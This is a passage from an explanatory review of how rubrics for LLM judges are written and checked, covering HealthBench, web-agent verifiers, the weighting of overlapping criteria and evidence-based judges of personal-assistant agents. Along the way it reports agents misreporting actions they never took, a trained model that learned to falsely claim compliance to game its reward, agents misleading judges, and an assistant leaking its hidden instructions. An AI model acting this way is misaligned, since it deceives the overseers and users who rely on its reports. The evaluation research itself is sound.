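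Absolute wording can also be imprecise. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that one automated judge seldom chose the top level of a factuality scale, although human raters often did. If the top level is "entirely accurate", a judge may withhold it for a trivial error that people would ignore. The researchers did not test whether different wording would have changed the result.

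A more specific criterion can easily become too rigid. For example, a criterion that accepts only the phrase "anticoagulant clinic" would fail a response that sends the patient to a pharmacist. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained a model to write more useful rubrics and compared 80 of them with 80 from the untrained model. The share that relied only on abstract questions such as "Is it accurate?" fell from 34% to 5%, but the share with requirements that went beyond the task rose from 13% to 19%. The training still helped overall, since the share with no errors rose from 35% to 53%.

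### How much vague wording divides physicians

Vague wording does not appear to be the main reason physicians disagree when they apply HealthBench criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas examined 60,896 marks that 186 physicians gave for the 34 shared criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, but which criterion they were applying explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement. If vague wording were the main cause, disagreement should differ much more between criteria. Criteria with more evaluative language did produce more disagreement, but evaluative language and two measures of length together explained only 1.2% of the variation.

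Missing information in the conversation had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases where the user had left out something important or phrased the question ambiguously, compared with 13% where there was no such uncertainty and 13% where the medical evidence itself was uncertain. A better rubric could help by specifying what a good response should do about missing information, such as ask the user for their current dose.

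These results don't show that vague wording is harmless. About 70% of the requirements in the 34 criteria were evaluative, so the study had few precise criteria to compare with vague ones. Most cases also had only two markers. Physicians who agree about a vague word may be relying on shared professional habits that a language model doesn't necessarily have.

Language-model judges seem to have trouble with vague criteria. *RubricEval* (2026), which tested judges on individual criteria, found that most did relatively badly on general requirements for quality, topic and task completion, none of which has a clear-cut test. They also did badly on format checks, which can be precise, so vagueness is not the only thing that makes a criterion hard to apply.

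### When a rubric makes a judge worse

A judge that ignored bad rubrics would at least do no worse than it does without one. Kawabata and Sugawara tested whether this happens. They trained two small models, Tulu3-8B-SFT and Qwen3-8B, to choose the better of two responses. The test came from a set in which the worse response has the more attractive style. The models also wrote several rubrics for each pair, and GPT-5 rated these from 1 to 5. On 300 pairs that had both a good rubric (4 or 5) and a bad one (1 or 2), the judges chose correctly this often:

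| Rubric | Tulu3-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Both judges scored more than 10 points lower with a bad rubric than with none, so they must have misjudged some pairs that they had judged correctly without one. The Tulu judge fell well below the 50% expected from guessing, which means the bad rubrics were pushing it towards the wrong responses. This may be because a judge with no clear standard for content pays more attention to style, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

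The size of the effect should be interpreted with some caution because the bad rubrics were partly selected for being misleading. GPT-5 saw both responses when it rated the rubrics, and its lowest rating was for rubrics that would lead to an incorrect judgement. The bad rubrics also included misaligned ones, such as one that applied a safety criterion to a puzzle about an apple and a plate, so the results don't isolate the effect of vagueness. The experiment shows that bad rubrics can do harm, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary rubrics do.

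Kawabata and Sugawara also trained judges to decide whether a rubric was helpful and to ignore it if it wasn't. When the share of bad rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the ordinary Qwen judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while the trained judge's fell only from 76% to 70%. This training works well for model-written rubrics but is riskier for a medical benchmark, where a judge might reject an unusual but correct criterion and replace a physician's standard with its own.

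### Whether judges follow detailed wording

Rewriting a vague criterion helps only if the judge follows the new wording. Early evidence was mixed. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2025) gave judges increasingly detailed instructions and measured how well their scores correlated with human ratings. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation was 0.414 when the prompt asked only for a general quality score, 0.468 when it named the criterion, and 0.469 when it also defined the criterion and described each score. Compared with the name alone, the full rubric raised the correlation for two small models, Llama3 8B (0.294 to 0.352) and Mistral (0.259 to 0.311), but lowered it for Phi3-Medium (0.367 to 0.334).

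A judge given only the name of a criterion, such as "coherence", can do well if it already interprets the word as most people do. The name is less likely to be enough when an expert wants something that most people wouldn't think of. In the same study, detailed rubrics helped most with less common qualities, such as whether a story was surprising.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test with HealthBench criteria. They reversed the meaning of a criterion, kept the response the same and checked whether the judge reversed its mark. It did so for only 16.8% of one model's responses and 32.2% of another's. Some of the unchanged marks may have been correct, since a response that never mentions aspirin, for instance, meets neither "recommends aspirin" nor "advises against aspirin". The test also used a small judge model from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B.

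Stronger judges follow precise criteria much better. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had people check 2,458 marks on research reports and records of coding work. The researchers first removed criteria that were subjective, bundled or impossible to check. They then measured accuracy as the average of the success rates on met and unmet criteria, so guessing would give 50%.

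| Marker | Research reports | Coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Human markers (average) | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |

On criteria without these flaws, the best judges were about as accurate as people, while the small Llama model did little better than guessing on the reports. Results from small judges, including Bagaria and colleagues' results, are therefore weak evidence about the strongest judges.

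Even strong judges don't always treat a rubric as its writer intended, because the numbers on a rating scale can influence them as well as the descriptions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers on rating scales, so that 1 meant excellent instead of 5, but kept the descriptions the same. When GPT-5.4 scored news summaries twice on the normal scale, it gave the same score 86.2% of the time. When it scored them once on each scale, the scores matched 81.9% of the time after conversion. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 97.7% and 80.8%. HealthBench avoids this problem because its judge marks each criterion only as met or not met.

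A judge can also replace a precise criterion with a related standard of its own. In an example from Peng and colleagues, a user asks a coding assistant to reveal a secret key. The assistant rightly refuses, but its refusal quotes a hidden instruction it was supposed to keep private. The criterion is that the assistant avoids revealing its hidden instructions, and the judge marks it as met because the assistant protected the key. The criterion's writer could make this mistake less likely by adding, "A refusal that quotes or paraphrases the hidden instructions does not meet this criterion."

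## Web-browsing agents: invented and overlapping criteria

Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics by hand. A web-browsing agent, which uses websites to do things like book a table, may face thousands of different tasks, so its developers often have a language model write a rubric for each one. Microsoft Research and Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers for AI agents, built a judge called the Universal Verifier that works this way. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the flaws in the judge's early rubrics and how the team fixed them.

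Some of those rubrics tested for things the user had not requested, and others penalized a single mistake several times. The finished judge accepts very few failed attempts, but better rubrics are only part of the reason. Researchers at Meta handle overlapping criteria more mathematically, by filtering out near-duplicates and reweighting criteria whose scores tend to agree.

### How the judge scores an attempt

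The judge receives the task and a trace, which is a record of the agent's actions and what it saw, mainly screenshots. A language model writes the rubric. The judge then finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion and awards points, including partial credit.

The judge gives a process score and an outcome. The process score is the usual rubric score, and 0.8 or more counts as success. The outcome is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login page it has no password for can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome.

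### Criteria that the task never stated

Rosset and colleagues call invented requirements "phantom criteria". In one task, a user wanted to find a live music event in Nashville on the ticket website Eventbrite, and then songs by any of its performers on Spotify. The table shows the points for one attempt at this task under both an early rubric and a repaired one.

| Criterion | Early rubric | Repaired rubric |
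|---|---|---|
| Event name, date and venue | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| List of performers | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Spotify search | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Choice of songs | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Ticket price | 0/1 | removed |
| Link to the event | 0/1 | removed |
| Links to Spotify | 0/1 | removed |
| Score | 5/9 (56%), failure | 5/6 (83%), success |

The agent earned five points both times, but the three invented criteria raised the number of points available, which changed the result from success to failure.

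Removing invented criteria does not always turn a failing score into a passing one. In another task, the agent had to find the cheapest well-rated hotel in Jakarta and give the name and address of the nearest coffee shop. The early rubric also required the hotel's price and address, and the agent scored 2/8. Without those two criteria it would have scored 2/4, which is still a failure. The repaired rubric gave the agent 9/9, partly because it awarded full points for finding the hotel, while the early rubric had awarded none.

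The instructions for writing rubrics now limit criteria to what the task requires and forbid points for information the user did not request. This rule needs care because users don't state everything they expect. Someone who asks an agent to compare delivery times does not say to leave the shopping basket alone. When an agent put the product in the basket, the judge added a criterion against this after the attempt and gave the agent 0 out of 2 on it. The judge adds such a criterion only if the rubric does not already penalise the action, to avoid penalising it twice.

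### One mistake charged several times

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a shop's cheapest steel water bottle, report its price and delivery date, and put it in the basket without paying. The rubric has five criteria worth one point each. The agent chooses the wrong bottle but does everything else correctly.

| Criterion | Mistake charged each time | Mistake charged once |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the cheapest steel bottle | not met | not met |
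| Reports its price | not met | met |
| Reports its delivery date | not met | met |
| Puts it in the basket | not met | met |
| Stops before paying | met | met |
| Score | 1/5 (20%) | 4/5 (80%) |

If the judge penalizes the mistake each time, an agent that chooses the wrong bottle and then gives up also scores 20%. The later steps therefore earn no credit, and training on this score would not teach the agent to do them.

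Rosset and colleagues tell the judge to mark each step by whether it was reasonable given what the agent knew at that point. A rubric writer can also put this into the criteria, for example by asking for the price of "the bottle the agent selected". In one attempt, the agent had to find which member of NSYNC and the Backstreet Boys had the longest surname and report his net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for then reporting Timberlake's net worth.

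The user still gets the wrong answer, though, and 80% is exactly the pass mark for process. The attempt would fail on outcome, but developers don't always use that measure. For *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a later family of web agents from Microsoft, the researchers kept attempts on live websites as training examples if they scored at least 80% on process and passed two other checks, one for efficiency and one for consulting the user when necessary. An attempt with the wrong bottle could pass all three. If the first criterion were worth 2 points instead of 1, the attempt would score 4/6, or 67%, and fail.

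Microsoft had some evidence for filtering training data by process. In a blog post about the judge, Rosset and colleagues report training a model on 3,000 attempts that different judges had approved. The model completed 28% of tasks on the Online-Mind2Web benchmark when they filtered the attempts by process score, 24% when they filtered by outcome, and 20% when they used their old judge. They suspect that a few imperfections in the examples helped. With 9,000 attempts, the model completed 29% of tasks with either the process or the outcome filter.

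Duplicate criteria also give one property extra weight, because their points add up. If a rubric tests three properties for one point each, each property counts for a third of the score. If it lists one of them three times in different words, that property counts for 3 of 5 points, or 60%, and the other two count for 20% each.

In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found overlapping criteria in a task at Scale AI. An agent had to turn a messy dataset into a spreadsheet, a report and a set of slides, and the rubric scored the same figures in all three. The researchers merged the repeated criteria. The writer should reword the bottle criteria instead, because each tests a separate step that would go untested if the criterion were deleted.

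### Rubrics tailored to the agent, and conditional criteria

In early versions of the judge, a single call to a language model both wrote the rubric and scored the attempt. The model tended to write criteria that the agent could satisfy or that matched what the agent had done. For instance, if the agent had forgotten the delivery date, the rubric might not mention it. The judge now uses one call to write the rubric from the task alone and another to score the attempt.

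A rubric written in advance can penalize a correct answer, because the writer can't know what the agent will find. One user wanted the cost of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi on certain dates, or to be told if there were no flights. The rubric gave 2 points for searching correctly, 7 for finding out whether flights existed and 4 for reporting the cost. If there had been no flights, an agent that correctly said so would have scored 9/13, or 69%, and failed.

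The solution was to make the last criterion conditional. If no flights exist, the judge removes that criterion's 4 points from the total and the agent scores 9/9. In the actual attempt there were flights, and the agent earned only 1 of the 4 points, for a total of 10/13. The judge uses the agent's screenshots to decide whether a condition holds, so if an agent searches for the wrong dates and finds nothing, the judge could drop a criterion that should have counted.

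### How much the better rubrics helped

One of the researchers spent three weeks improving the judge and compared each version with human labels. Over 32 experiments, the judge's agreement with those labels on outcomes, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from near zero to about 0.7. Rosset and colleagues credit roughly half of the gain to rubric design, but they call this estimate anecdotal, and they did not test the finished judge with the old rubrics.

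The researchers also compared the new judge with two earlier ones, WebVoyager and WebJudge, which don't use rubrics. They ran the earlier judges both with their original models and with GPT-5.2, the model in the new judge. The table gives the results for outcomes on 140 attempts.

| Judge | Model | Failed attempts accepted | Successful attempts rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
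| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

The new judge has a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 45% and 22% for the original judges. Most of that difference disappears when the earlier judges use GPT-5.2, although they then reject many more successful attempts. With the same model, the new judge makes fewer errors of both kinds, but it also selects screenshots differently and checks the agent's claims against them, so the comparison can't isolate the rubric's effect. Rosset and colleagues credit the judge's advantage in this test to how it handles screenshots.

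Another experiment is more informative about rubrics because it kept the scoring model the same and changed which model wrote the rubric. When GPT-5.4 scored attempts with its own rubrics, it gave a passing process score to 26% of the attempts that people had failed. With rubrics by GPT-5.2, it passed only 9%. The percentages fit a total of 34 failed attempts, which would make this a fall from nine to three. The same change lowered the share from 29% to 12% for GPT-5.1 and from 21% to 9% for o3. The rubric clearly matters, but every model wrote its rubrics with the repaired instructions, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of the repairs.

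The researcher had improved the judge on the same 140 attempts, so its results on them are probably better than they would be on new attempts. The 106 labelled attempts that Browserbase contributed are a fairer test. On these, the judge accepted 8% of failed attempts and reached a kappa of 0.58 with human labels, about the same as the agreement between two people.

However, people gave those labels after they had seen the judge's verdict and its reasons. Against the labels they gave beforehand, the judge's kappa was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between two people. Some of the changes were surely corrections. One person passed an agent's search for the cheapest Porsche 911 that met certain conditions, then changed the label when the judge pointed out a cheaper one in the results. But the claim that the judge agrees with people about outcomes as much as they agree with each other depends on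 labels that the judge had influenced.

### An automated attempt to build the same judge

Rosset and colleagues also had a coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, try to build the judge. They deleted all of the roughly 2,000 lines of prompts, left the code, and gave the agent their design principles. The agent had to raise kappa without accepting more failed attempts. A second agent checked that it was not copying test examples into the prompts.

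In about a day, the agent reached a kappa of around 0.55, which the researchers describe as about 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time. It mostly adjusted thresholds and wording to fix individual errors, whereas the expert had made the largest gains with general rules, such as separating trivial faults from critical ones.

When the agent started from the expert's prompts instead, it found further improvements. One was a rule against criteria that test something related to the question rather than the question itself, such as the number of remote job adverts when the user asks how many people work remotely. The gains are hard to measure, though, because the same prompts produced kappas from 0.64 to 0.71 on different runs. The agent rejected one set of changes because kappa had fallen, then accepted the same changes two experiments later, after the baseline was remeasured.

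### Filtering and reweighting overlapping criteria

The Universal Verifier avoids overlap mainly through instructions to the model that writes the rubric. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, look at how criteria behave on real responses. Their method works on text responses and has five steps:

1. A language model reads the task and eight sample responses, then proposes criteria.
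2. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the model proposes two narrower ones. A criterion that most responses meet does little to show which response is best.
3. Filters reject new criteria that favour a weak model's responses over a strong model's, contradict an existing criterion or largely repeat one. The last filter asks a language model whether an existing criterion already covers at least 70% of the new one's meaning.
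4. The process stops once the filters have rejected 15 criteria. On JudgeBench, rubrics grew from an average of 7.4 criteria to about 20.
5. A formula sets the weights according to how strongly the criteria correlate.

#### Why correlated criteria add little

Shen and colleagues treat each criterion as a vote on which of two responses is better. Under their assumptions, the probability that the weighted vote picks the wrong response has this upper limit:

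P(error) ≤ exp(−(wᵀμ)² ÷ (2wᵀΣw))

Here w lists the weights and μ lists each criterion's edge, or how strongly its votes tend towards the better response. The matrix Σ describes the errors in the votes, including how much different criteria share errors. Useful criteria lower the limit by increasing the numerator, while shared errors raise it by increasing the denominator.

The effect is easier to see if m criteria all have the same weight, edge μ and error variance σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ:

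P(error) ≤ exp(−(μ² ÷ 2σ²) × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ))

The last part, m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ), is the number of independent criteria that would give the same limit. Twenty criteria count as 20 if their errors are uncorrelated, but as only 1.9 if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, a thousand criteria would count as fewer than two.

#### How the weights change

The best weights depend on how well each criterion identifies the better response, which nobody can calculate without knowing which responses are better. Shen and colleagues therefore assume that the useful information is spread evenly once they remove the correlations between criteria, and set the weights in proportion to Σ^(−1/2)**1**, where **1** is a column of ones.

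Suppose a rubric has three near-duplicate criteria and one unrelated criterion, all with the same variance. With equal weights, the duplicated property counts three times as much as the unrelated one. Under the formula, each duplicate gets about 1/√3, or 0.58, of the unrelated criterion's weight, so together they count 1.73 times as much. The formula reduces the overcounting but doesn't eliminate it, so the filter is still needed to remove duplicates.

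The weights can also penalise criteria for agreeing when both are correct. Shen and colleagues estimate the correlations from responses without knowing which are good, so the estimates don't distinguish criteria that share an error from criteria that both correctly recognise good responses.

#### Results

The table shows how often two judges chose the better response on JudgeBench and on PPE, a set of human preferences between chatbot responses.

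| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| From the task alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| From the task and sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Split and filtered, weights chosen by a model | 72.4% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% |
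| Split and filtered, correlation weights | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Sample responses made the largest difference, but rubrics beat having no rubric in all four columns only after splitting and filtering. The samples were separate from the two responses that the judge compared, so the model could not tailor its criteria to those two. Correlation weights added 2.5 to 3.7 points over equal weights, but only about one point over weights chosen by a model. GPT-4o's 0.9-point gain over the model-chosen weights on JudgeBench amounts to about three of the 350 pairs. Shen and colleagues did not test splitting and filtering separately, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from removing overlap.

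They also used the rubrics to train small models. Qwen3-4B's overall score on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of the original HealthBench, rose from 55.9% to 61.7%. It rose to 60.1% with equal weights and to 59.3% with ordinary rubrics based on sample responses. During training, the reward from the new rubrics rose by up to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier methods. That comparison is less informative because each method's reward came from its own rubric, and criteria that few responses meet at first leave more room for improvement.

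The published examples show that the filter misses some duplicates. The rubric for "Write me an essay about monkeys" grew to 33 criteria, two of which cover monkeys' role in biodiversity through their interactions with other species.

Splitting also produced many invented criteria. One task was to work out how many apples are left if there are 10 today and someone ate one yesterday. Its final rubric gives credit for a creative interpretation with narrative elements. In another task, the user wanted the shortest possible sales email, but the rubric has 30 criteria, including an analogy, statistics, case studies and a description of the service's technical methods. An email that met them all could not be short. The method looks for differences between responses, but the user may not care about them.

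### When one property should count twice

If one property should count double, the simplest way is to give its criterion twice the points. If the judge is consistent, the score is the same as with two copies of the criterion, but reviewers can see the weight and question it. Repeating a criterion could also reduce the effect of the judge's random errors, but marking the whole rubric several times and taking the median does this without changing the weights. The Universal Verifier has an option to do this.

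One mistake can also justify losing nearly all the points. If an agent orders the wrong medicine, a correct delivery date does not help the patient. The designer could make the choice of medicine a condition for passing, which is clearer than relying on several later criteria to fail with it.

Shi and colleagues show why a criterion with ordinary weight may not lower the score enough when a core fact is wrong. They changed the most important number in the finished documents for 38 tasks, then scored the documents with automated checks. The checks missed the error in 25 cases. In the other 13, one check caught it, but the weighted average fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%. They recommend strict pass-or-fail checks for core facts alongside the detailed score.

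Criteria that look like duplicates may test different things. If a company needs its slides to agree with its spreadsheet, a rubric can have one criterion for whether the spreadsheet's figures are correct and another for whether the slides match them. An agent that makes an error in the spreadsheet and copies it into the slides fails the first criterion but meets the second.

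## Personal-assistant agents: criteria that cannot be checked from the answer alone

The web agents in the previous section left screenshots for the judge. A personal-assistant agent works in a user's files, accounts and messages, and a judge that reads only its final reply may learn almost nothing about what it did. Such a judge cannot check many criteria, however clearly they are worded.

In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) compared five judges that ran on the same language model. The judge that read only the agent's reply scored 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the judge that also searched the saved data and the trace scored 0.96. Instead of giving the judge more evidence, a rubric writer can often put the missing fact into the criterion or have a program check it, and should sometimes delete the criterion.

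### The house-fund report

A user asked an agent to track February's spending and update a report on a house fund. The agent replied only that it had done so. Its trace contained 51 events, including 19 tool calls. The table shows three of the rubric's 30 criteria.

| Criterion | Where the evidence is | What it showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stored house-fund goal is $20,000 | Saved data | The goal is $20,000 | met |
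| The agent consulted the Chase account before reporting the total | Trace | The lookup came first | met |
| The saved Amazon total matches the account data | Saved report and trace | The report has $1,147, the account data $1,832.48 | not met |

A judge that saw only the reply would have to guess all three verdicts. It could easily miss that the report understates the user's Amazon spending by $685.48.

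Each of these criteria is clear and tests one thing, and a judge with the right evidence can decide them all. A writer therefore has to know what the judge will see, because the wording alone doesn't show whether the judge can check a criterion.

### Five judges on 100 tasks

Sanayei and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, built a judge called Sauron and compared it with four existing judges. In each of 100 tasks, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 handled an open-ended request, such as auditing the user's subscriptions, in a simulated collection of personal data. Two people with access to all the evidence judged whether each of the 2,586 criteria was met. They agreed on 95%, and a senior annotator settled the rest. The agent failed about 30% of the criteria.

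The researchers measured how well each judge found these unmet criteria. Precision is the share of the judge's "not met" verdicts that were correct, and recall is the share of the unmet criteria that the judge found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The judge that saw only the reply had a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.83, which gives an F1 of 0.65. A judge that marked every criterion as not met would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.30, which gives an F1 of 0.46.

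All five judges saw the reply. The table shows what else they could examine, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the model.

| Judge | Saved data | Trace | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | yes | yes | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | yes | no | 0.92 | $388 |
| Archipelago | yes | no | 0.92 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | no | no | 0.65 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | yes | yes | 0.52 | $235 |

Rao and Callison-Burch tested their toolkit, Autorubric, on written answers, not on agents' work in files and accounts. On personal-assistant tasks, it wrongly failed 557 criteria and wrongly passed 131, so it usually erred by denying credit for work it had no access to. Some of these errors may be cases where it gave no verdict, which the researchers also counted as wrong.

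Agent-as-a-Judge did worst even though it had access to all the evidence, apparently because it didn't find the relevant parts. It follows a fixed sequence of steps designed for programming tasks, and it processed less than half as much text as Autorubric.

The evidence a judge saw also mattered more than the strength of its model. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model, Sauron reached an F1 of 0.91 for a total of $7.80. The judge that saw only the reply did not exceed 0.70 with any of the eight models in the study.

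Gandalf reached an F1 of 0.90 on criteria about the agent's actions even though it did not see the trace, and Autorubric did better on these criteria (0.77) than on the others (0.61). F1 tends to be higher where more criteria are unmet, so scores on the two groups of criteria are not strictly comparable. Some actions also leave evidence in the saved data. A judge can infer others from the reply, but only reliably if the agent reports its work honestly.

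### How Sauron checks a claim

Sauron does not rely on the agent's account, or even on its own first impression of the evidence. It works in five steps:

1. A small model groups the criteria that probably need the same evidence. The Amazon and Chase criteria belong together because both depend on the account data.
2. An investigating model searches the saved data and the trace, and reads only the parts that look relevant.
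3. The investigator submits each finding as a claim with the exact location of its source. One claim is that the stored goal is $20,000.
4. A separate checker fetches the content from that location. A program compares exact values, while claims that need interpretation go to another model call. This call sees only the claim and the source, so the investigator's reasoning can't influence it.
5. The investigator proposes a verdict. Sauron accepts it only if the verified claims support it, and keeps those claims as a receipt.

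In one example, the investigator claims that the agent emailed the report, but the checker can't retrieve the source and rejects the claim. Showing that something did not happen is harder, because a search that finds nothing may have used the wrong words. Sauron therefore checks every recorded tool call to establish that the agent never used a certain tool.

Sanayei and colleagues removed parts of Sauron and measured the effect on 860 verdicts. Removing the trace lowered F1 by 0.15. Removing the claim checks lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%, so most of the benefit on these tasks came from the evidence in the trace. The checks may help more against an agent that has learned to mislead the judge, but the researchers have not yet used Sauron as a reward in training.

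### Agents that report work they did not do

Sanayei and colleagues also inserted known faults into recorded tasks. For example, they deleted a tool call from the trace, added a sentence to the reply describing an action the agent never took, or changed a saved value so that it no longer matched what the agent had reported. They paired each of the 637 faulty versions with a clean one to measure false alarms. They tested Gandalf and Autorubric twice, once as usual and once with the full trace.

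| Judge | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric with the trace | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf with the trace | 74% | 7% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% |
| Archipelago | 58% | 50% |
| Gandalf | 52% | 43% |
| Autorubric | 51% | 68% |

The trace helped both judges a great deal, but they still performed worse than Sauron. Gandalf had particular trouble when an agent tried to save something and the data did not change. Although it could see both the trace and the saved data, its false alarm rate for this fault was 10 percentage points higher than its detection rate. Sauron made no errors on this fault, probably because it is instructed to compare the trace with the saved data.

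Reading the whole trace also has advantages. When the researchers moved an action to the wrong place in the sequence, Autorubric with the trace judged every pair correctly, while Sauron's detection rate was only 69 percentage points above its false alarm rate.

The scoring probably penalized Autorubric for correct answers. When the researchers changed only a saved value, which Autorubric can't see, the faulty and clean versions looked identical to it. If it had marked both as met or both as not met, it would have been right about one of them, and its detection and false alarm rates would have been equal. Instead, its detection rate was 94 points lower than its false alarm rate, so it was scored as wrong on both versions in nearly every pair. It probably answered that it could not assess the criterion, which was correct given what it could see, but the researchers counted that answer as an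 error each time.

### Four kinds of uncheckable criteria

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which a judge can lack evidence. The text may not show the state of files, databases or web pages, or the verdict may depend on facts that the judge doesn't know. Dividing the criteria further is more useful to a rubric writer, because different kinds need different fixes.

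| The criterion depends on | Example | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| An action | Consulted the Chase account before reporting the total | Give the judge the trace |
| A fact the judge may not know | Names a winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics | List the accepted names in the criterion |
| A cited source | The cited guideline supports the recommended dose | Supply the guideline or let the judge look it up |
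| A count or pattern | Uses the letter p at least 15 times | Run a program |

Developers can look for such criteria before scoring begins. Sanayei and colleagues had Gemini 3.7 Flash read only the text of each criterion and classify the evidence it needed. The model's decisions about whether a criterion concerned the outcome or the agent's actions matched a manual review of 200 criteria 99% of the time. RIFT's measurements, by contrast, hardly detected uncheckable criteria. It seems easier for a model to identify the evidence a criterion needs than to tell whether the criterion is flawed. A developer can then compare that evidence with what the judge will receive.

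#### Facts the judge may not know

The rubric-writing instructions in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reject the criterion "Mentions the capital city of Canada" and replace it with one that names Ottawa. Most judges know the capital of Canada, but a judge that took the original wording literally could still give the point to a response that calls Toronto the capital, because the response mentions a capital. For the Nobel Prize criterion, the instructions list all three winners, Pierre Agostini, Ferenc Krausz and Anne L'Huillier, so the judge doesn't have to remember or search for them.

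A criterion is self-contained if it includes everything the judge needs. This matters even more when the judge sees one criterion at a time, as in *Rubricon* (2026), because it can't use the others as context. *Rubricon* gives the example of a criterion that requires a P/E (the ratio of share price to earnings) of 22.2 without naming the company or year. The improved version specifies T-Mobile USA and the year ending 31 December 2024.

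A self-contained criterion is reliable only if the fact in it is correct. If the rubric writer swaps two digits in the Amazon total, every correct report fails, and nothing alerts the judge to the error. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) therefore tells the model that writes the rubric to include specific facts only when it is highly certain of them, and not to invent any.

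Some facts also change over time. Peng and colleagues audited 300 criteria before building their test of judges, and later removed about 6% of the criteria in their sources as ambiguous or unverifiable. One example required the "most up-to-date" information without specifying a source or a date. The writer could add a date and the facts known then, or delete the criterion. If an agent works with a live bank account, the correct total may change from day to day. A criterion such as "matches the account data" is then better than one that gives a fixed amount, but the judge has to see the data.

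#### Sources the response cites

A judge can see that a response cites a guideline, but not whether the guideline supports the recommended dose. Without the source, the judge has to rely on what it learned in training. You et al. warn that it may then penalise a valid approach because the approach is unfamiliar.

If the rubric writer knows which source matters, the simplest fix is to put the relevant passage in the judge's prompt. Otherwise the judge needs to be able to retrieve the sources itself. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with and without tools on 516 attempts at tasks involving web searches, databases and office software. Tools and access to the environment raised F1 by an average of 0.13, but only to 0.72. The two models that used the tools, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, are now well behind the best, so current judges may do better. But a judge with a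 search tool still has to decide what to look for and when it has found enough.

If a rubric writer can't supply the source, deleting the criterion may be better than checking for something visible instead, such as a link beside every dose, because an invented link would pass that check.

#### Counts and patterns

A judge can have all the evidence for a criterion and still decide it badly. Language models often miscount when they only read the text. In a test by Rao and Callison-Burch, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 70% of the responses labelled as too short but only 14% of those labelled as too long. Whether an answer is too long is partly a matter of opinion, but a program can check whether it exceeds 200 words.

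In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) call a criterion mechanical if a program can compute the verdict from the response text, as with word limits, banned terms, required formats and arithmetic. Their judge writes and runs a short Python program for these criteria and uses its own reasoning for the rest.

In one of Liu and Wang's examples, a user asks for advice about colleges and wants the letter p to appear at least 15 times. One response has 16 and the other 13. Their judge counted the letters with a program and preferred the correct response in all six runs. An earlier judge, Rubric-ARM, wrote the same criterion but could only read the responses. It preferred the wrong one in all six comparisons, sometimes stating that only that response met the requirement.

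Such errors can affect training. Liu and Wang trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using different judges to provide the reward. After training with Rubric-ARM, 56 of its 541 responses to a test of instruction-following explicitly claimed to follow the instructions, compared with one before training. The share of prompts on which it actually followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. With Liu and Wang's judge, that share rose to 76.0%, and at most two responses made such a claim. A claim of compliance can't change the number that a program returns, but the judges differed in other ways too, so the program may not fully explain the better results.

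#### Actions

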